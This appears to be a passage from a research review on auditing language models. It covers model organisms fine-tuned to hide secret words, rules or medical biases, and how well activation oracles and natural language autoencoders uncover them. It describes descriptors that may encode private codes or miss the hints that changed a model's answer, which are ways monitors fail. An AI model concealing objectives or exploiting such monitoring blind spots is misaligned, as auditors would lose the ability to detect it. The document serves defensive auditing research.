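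Szablewski and colleagues' document-trained OLMo models also saw less training data, at most 1,440 examples compared with 40,000 documents in the earlier study. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents also left fainter traces, so mixing may have had less to remove in the OLMo models.

### Damage to the rest of the model

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, which may make it a poor stand-in for a model that people would deploy. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* had raised a similar concern a few months earlier. This problem is different from the worry, discussed above, that planted behaviours are too easy to find.

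Wang and colleagues propose checking four things besides the behaviour itself. The first two concern ability: accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the quality of chat replies on a benchmark called MT-Bench. The third is whether the model still reasons in its usual style. A language model sees a worked solution to a school maths problem and judges whether it came from the organism or the original. If the judge is right in a share d of cases, the score is

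style score = min(2(1 − d), 1).

A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the score is 0.5. The fourth check translates the average activation difference into words, as Minder and colleagues did, and reports the share unrelated to the planted behaviour.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of the Pando models that decide whether to buy a car. They also retrained each with DPO to follow the same rule at least 95% of the time. The table shows the average scores as a percentage of a perfect match with the original Gemma model.

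| Check | Released models | Retrained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 97% | 98% |
| Chat quality | 86% | 94% |
| Reasoning style | 47% | 88% |
| Unrelated activation differences | 99% | 99% |

The released models followed their rules well, so the usual check on a model organism would have missed the damage. They also showed almost no trace of their training in the average activation differences, so a model can pass this test for narrow training and still be damaged in other ways.

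### Does damage hide the behaviour?

Wang and colleagues then reran nine of Pando's methods on the released and retrained models to test whether each method improved most on the models whose general condition had improved most. The logit lens did, and changes in the four scores explained 25% of the variation in how much its accuracy changed, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. Circuit tracing showed a similar but less robust link, and the other seven methods showed no reliable one.

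In one of these models, the car's brand largely determined the answer. When the model rejected a BMW, the word "BMW" had an average rank of 22.6 in the logit lens's output before retraining and 7.9 after. The investigator's accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56% to 76%.

Comparing models that have different rules is less reliable. Among the 80 released models, almost every method did better on those with better general abilities, including the baseline that sees only ten of the model's answers. The model's general knowledge can't affect that baseline, because the ten answers follow from the rule. Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to simple rules, which are easier to guess and do less damage to general abilities when taught. The correlation disappeared once they accounted for how simple each rule was. Their before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because the rule stays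 the same.

In 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, MMLU correlated strongly with the logit lens's score. After subtracting the average for each behaviour, the rank correlation was +0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92). Behaviours seemed to show more clearly in less damaged models.

There are several reasons not to rely on this figure. It applies only when the logit lens reads the model's own activations; the correlation is +0.16 when it reads the difference from the original model. Activation oracles showed no significant correlation in either case. The type of training also explains most of it. A randomly chosen DPO model beat a randomly chosen imitation-trained one 90% of the time on MMLU and 96% on the logit lens, so DPO might raise both scores without one affecting the other.

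The logit-lens scores are also tiny. Even the best submarine model assigned only 0.087% of the probability to relevant words. The token the judge most often counted as submarine-related was "/sub", which, like "/nav", could be a fragment of web-page code. When Szablewski and colleagues read the models' own activations at the same layer, they found no scores above the noise. The Pando comparison is much better evidence that damage can make a behaviour harder to find.

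The relationship can also go the other way, as it did for some biases in a third set of models. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They kept the 163 versions that showed their bias often enough with the targeted patients and rarely with others. For the bias about Asian patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more relevant words in versions with better chat quality (rank correlation +0.29). For the biases about women and young patients, it revealed fewer (−0.40 and −0.49).

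### Merging a model back towards the original

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest training the behaviour in and then moving the weights part of the way back:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained.

The value of q sets how far each weight moves from its original value (q = 0) to its fully trained value (q = 1). If a weight was 1.0 before training and 1.5 after, setting q to 0.8 gives 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4. The method relies on the model's general abilities recovering faster than the planted behaviour fades. In one model with the age bias, the behaviour was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below the required rate when q was lowered to 0.6. As q decreased, medical accuracy and reasoning style moved closer to those of the original model.

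Merging produced small average gains. On a combined score where 1 means indistinguishable from the original, it raised the DPO models from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, and by 0.005 or less for the other two. Only 58 of 315 merged candidates still met the requirements for the behaviour. Merging changes how far training moved the weights, but not the direction. If narrow training has left a trace, the merged model may therefore keep a fainter version of it, which a tool that rescales the activation difference might still detect. The medical models don't provide a test of this because they had almost no such trace before merging.

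### An error without a fixed direction

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, to dilute the trace of the training subject. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because it can change the model's style. In the medical models, adding chat data lowered the style score in all six comparisons, by 0.028 to 0.157, and the models picked up habits from the added data, such as writing their reasoning as bullet points. A change in style matters most if the investigator reads the model's reasoning, while a trace of the subject matters most if the tool compares activations with the original model's. Mixing in the original model's own replies might dilute the subject without importing a new style, but none of these studies tested that.

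Narrow training can give a tool an easy clue, while damage to the model can hide the rule the tool is meant to find. A single model organism may have both problems, and which one matters more seems to depend on the tool and the behaviour. An evaluator therefore can't correct for them by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

The most realistic model organism also may not be the one most like the original model. Wang and colleagues assume that it should resemble the original on general prompts, but the training that produces a natural behaviour may also change many other things about the model. Their checks expose accidental damage well, but a high score doesn't show that the model represents a behaviour as it would if the behaviour had arisen naturally.

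### What a benchmark needs to report

The ranking of tools can depend on the mix of training methods in a benchmark. Suppose tool A finds 90% of behaviours planted by ordinary fine-tuning and 10% of those in distilled models, while tool B finds 60% and 50%. If nine tenths of the models are fine-tuned and the rest are distilled, A finds 82% of the behaviours overall and B finds 59%. If half are distilled, A finds 50% and B finds 55%. A benchmark should therefore include some integrated or distilled models and report results separately for each training method.

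A benchmark should report how often each model shows its behaviour, both when it should and when it shouldn't, and match these rates between the versions it compares. It should also report each model's general abilities next to the original model's, so that readers can see whether a tool failed on a model whose abilities were damaged. It should include models without the behaviour, as in an auditing game.

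Readers also need to know whether a tool had access to the original model. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version, but an auditor may not have a suitable earlier version. Tools that need one belong in a separate ranking from those that don't.

Even a benchmark that reported all this would rank tools only on planted behaviours. To test whether the ranking carries over to ordinary models, researchers could collect unwanted behaviours that users or developers discovered in those models, and give the same tools to investigators who don't know about the behaviours. A similar ranking would be much better evidence than any resemblance between a model organism and its original.

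## Written descriptions of a model's activations

Most of the tools described so far produce scores, directions or lists of words that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this criticism of sparse autoencoders. A newer kind of tool gives an activation to a second language model, which describes it in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are easy to read, but it is hard to tell whether their content comes from the activation or from the second model.

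### Two ways to train a describer

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation. The oracle and the target model, the one under inspection, are usually the same chat model with two different sets of small weight changes. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, describe a typical set-up. The target reads a prompt, and the researcher records its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle then reads a question that contains ten placeholder tokens. At an early layer, its own activation rₖ at each placeholder becomes

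rₖ + s‖rₖ‖ hₖ/‖hₖ‖,

where hₖ is one of the target's activations and s is normally 1. This adds the direction of the target's activation, rescaled to the length of the oracle's own. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. They include questions about the target's system prompt, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the tokens around the recorded activation.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains them together, with the reward

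−2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)).

The reward is 0 if ĥ points in the same direction as h and −2 if they are at right angles. The text must contain information about h for the reward to be high.

But it doesn't have to mean what an English reader thinks it means. Suppose the verbaliser writes "law" for every activation about cooking and "cooking" for every activation about law, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions are as good as before, but the descriptions are wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, gives a general proof. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts. If the verbaliser applies σ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

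R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

so no score that depends only on the reconstruction can detect the private code.

Actual NLAs are unlikely to scramble everything, because they are first trained on plain English explanations written by another language model. But further training doesn't keep the explanations true. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA from implausible explanations. After training, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, while an ordinary NLA explained 70%. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's, which was down from 21% at the start of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations become more informative over training. This could still be true, because a text can carry more information about an activation while making more false claims.

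Oracles and NLAs can also describe something the target didn't compute. If the target reads "Marie Curie did her research in" and the describer answers "Paris", the target may have worked out the city. Or the activation may only have revealed the words the target was reading, and the describer supplied "Paris" from its own knowledge.

### Passing the test without the activations

Information is privileged if someone can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a method needs privileged information to do well on existing tests. They examined two methods older than activation oracles. Patchscopes, described in the previous section, reads one activation at a time and needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to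 answer questions about all the activations in a layer, much as an oracle does.

The usual test consists of factual questions about something named in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues ran this test, then gave the same language model only the input text and the question. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| What the describer receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
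|---|---|---|
| All activations in a layer (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A good score on this test is therefore not evidence of privileged information. With Llama, LIT did beat the text-only baseline on athletes' sports and positions, but this may be because LIT is trained to answer briefly and the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens.

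A describer doesn't see the input text, so Li and colleagues also checked whether it could recover the text from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method averaged 0.64 accuracy, compared with 0.61 for LIT on the same layer. LIT could therefore have passed by recovering the target's input and answering from that, although this doesn't prove that it did.

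### Facts that only the target knows

Li and colleagues propose testing describers on facts that only the target has learned. Their dataset, PersonaQA, contains biographies and interviews of fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tune the target, but not the describer, on these texts. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with a person's name. In another, they are shuffled between people, and in a third, both the people and the attributes are made up.

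| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are averages over the six attributes for Llama. LIT's accuracy falls sharply when a name no longer helps it guess, so the first row makes it look more useful than it is. When given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, LIT gave answers that matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes scores 12% on shuffled facts mainly because it gets one attempt per layer and there are few sports and board games to choose from.

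The zeros for invented attributes are harder to interpret, because the describer would have to produce a word it had never seen, and the activations may also contain little about the attributes. In a larger version of the test, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, a linear probe averaged only 25% accuracy, compared with roughly 10% for guessing.

The reverse experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues taught the describer the invented facts and gave it activations from a target that had never learned them. LIT's accuracy averaged 27%, and it was no higher (24%) when the target had learned the facts too, as we'd expect if the answers came from the describer.

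These experiments didn't include activation oracles or NLAs, but the same test would work for them. Li and colleagues also suggest using inputs that the target and the describer normally respond to differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the describer's answer.

### Secret words

Another such test uses the models from the section on planted behaviours that were trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The secret is an ordinary word that any describer can produce, and it appears nowhere in the text. Torrielli and colleagues used 20 versions of each target, each with a different secret. They gave each version 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", recorded its activations before it replied, and asked the oracle for the word in three ways, for a total of 6,000 answers per oracle.

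Without the activations, the oracle would receive the same input for all 20 versions, so its accuracy could average at most 5%. Four oracles, based on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, named the right word in 22% to 43% of cases, so their answers must have depended on something that fine-tuning put into the targets.

A success on a single model is much weaker evidence than success across many models. Across 20 models with different secret words, an oracle that always answers "book" is right 5% of the time, but it is right 100% of the time on the model whose secret is "book". Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found a milder case of this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on 20 secret-word versions of each of four models. For each version, they subtracted the original model's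 activations from the fine-tuned model's on neutral prompts, such as a request for a riddle, and had the NLA describe the difference four times. They counted a success if any of the four descriptions contained the secret word.

The NLAs recovered most of the secret words. They often did best on tokens before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks, so an auditor could find the word before the model wrote anything.

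As a control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the descriptions for each version contained the other versions' secret words. Most words rarely appeared for the wrong model, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared for many of them. On Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of cases when the secret was a different word. If the NLA had named "book" in 45% of cases for the right model, that would be only five percentage points above the rate for the wrong models. Allowing four attempts makes false matches more likely, because a word with a 12% chance of appearing in any one description has a 1 − 0.88⁴ = 40% chance of appearing in at least one.

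This control can also lead researchers to discount a correct description. All 20 versions learned the same guessing game, so a description that mentions hints or secrets is correct for all of them. To test whether the NLA's mention of hints or secrets came from the activations, researchers would need to compare these models with ones fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained NLAs on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. For seven secret words left out of this training, the average rate of correct naming on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Other models' secret words mostly appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, so the NLA hadn't just learned to mention more nouns. "Snow" was an exception, appearing in up to 12.6% of descriptions for a wrong model. On Gemma-3-12B, the average rate of correct naming rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

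They also compared tools on three Qwen models trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An agent used each tool's output to guess the purpose of the training, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with the simpler activation-difference method from the previous section. An agent that could only send five prompts to each model averaged 1.80. Five prompts make a weak black-box baseline, and the models' narrow training may have made them unusually easy to interpret.

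### How confident to be in an answer

An oracle that is right 40% of the time would still be useful if an auditor could tell which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of attaching a confidence to each answer. They measured calibration, which is how well the confidence matches the actual accuracy, by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and calculating

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

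where n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also calculated the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Both are needed, because giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, would produce an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of only 0.5.

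| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

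The ranges cover the four oracles. The confidence number an oracle writes does not indicate whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. One Qwen oracle gave higher numbers to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

Scoring the 20 possible words worked best. When the oracles answered freely, nearly all their wrong answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". When restricted to the list, they chose the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so they had more information than their written answers contained. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list. Measuring agreement among samples doesn't require a list, though it is better calibrated when tuned on a few models with known secrets.

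### Blind spots from training

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model being audited, an obvious way to improve it, can make it worse at finding what that model hides. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word.

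Each oracle's blind spot for the word hidden by the model it was trained on carried over to a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

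A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, which suggests that the oracle received the information but didn't report it. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the target models may have recognised the particular fine-tuned model instead of the word, and the probes inside the oracle could have the same problem. Better evidence comes from an intervention, in which undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word most consistently. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in most of the training activations, whatever the question. The study covers only one base model and five words.

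An auditor can avoid this problem by using a describer trained on the original model, but the describer then has to work on activations that fine-tuning has changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs usually still worked after light fine-tuning. But on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens, reconstruction was so poor that the NLA was unusable.

### What a reader can learn

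Even a description that carries information may not help someone decide what is true. Denamganaï tested this using automated readers, mainly a language model judge, instead of people. Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose activations were being explained, read 96 chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset and wrote short true statements about each one. It then altered one or two details in each statement to make up to eight false versions. For example, it might change "trademark" to "copyright" in a statement that the user asks about trademark compliance. The judge read the NLA's explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation and picked the statement that the explanation supported.

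A judge can sometimes spot the true statement without any evidence, for example from how it is worded. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the explanation from a different conversation, and calculated

gain = (score − shuffled score)/(1 − shuffled score),

where the score is the average share of false statements that the true one beats, counting ties as half. The judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. When the target was Gemma-3-12B, the gain over 93 conversations was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was close to 100%.

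The explanations were better at conveying the general subject. When the false statements came from other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 for Qwen. This fits how NLAs are trained, since the reward does not directly depend on whether a text rules out a similar but false account. But the details may also have been missing from the activation, which came from a single token. A linear probe on the same activations had a gain of only 17%.

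Denamganaï also looked for a private code by comparing how much each reconstructor recovered from the same explanations. If Qwen's verbaliser and reconstructor shared a code, Qwen's reconstructor should recover more from Qwen's explanations than Gemma's reconstructor, which was never trained with that verbaliser. It didn't. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 points, but this advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true statements. A private code therefore can't explain why both NLAs did badly on details.

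These statements are all about the conversation, which an auditor could read directly. Another of Denamganaï's experiments comes closer to testing for privileged information. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If it chooses D with the hint and B without it, the hint changed the answer. In the control, the hint points to the answer that the model would have chosen anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the matching answer, so an auditor would need the run without the hint to tell the two cases apart.

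Here too, a judge who knew the correct answers could do well without learning anything about the model, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to wrong options, while the control hints often pointed to right ones. To remove this advantage, Denamganaï also scored the cases with wrong hints separately. Readers of the explanations had gains of at most 8% on every set of cases. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

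Linear probes on the same activations distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. The activations therefore contained relevant information that was missing from the explanations. The probes may have detected the model's uncertainty, since an uncertain model is easier to sway, but a description of that uncertainty would also have helped the judge. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better than the NLA, though Denamganaï prompted it only with "Describe this text." and never asked about the hint.

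When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs at Anthropic, they also applied them to model auditing. A worrying description can prompt an auditor to investigate further, but a harmless one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since the explanations in the hint experiment never mentioned the hint even when it had changed the answer.
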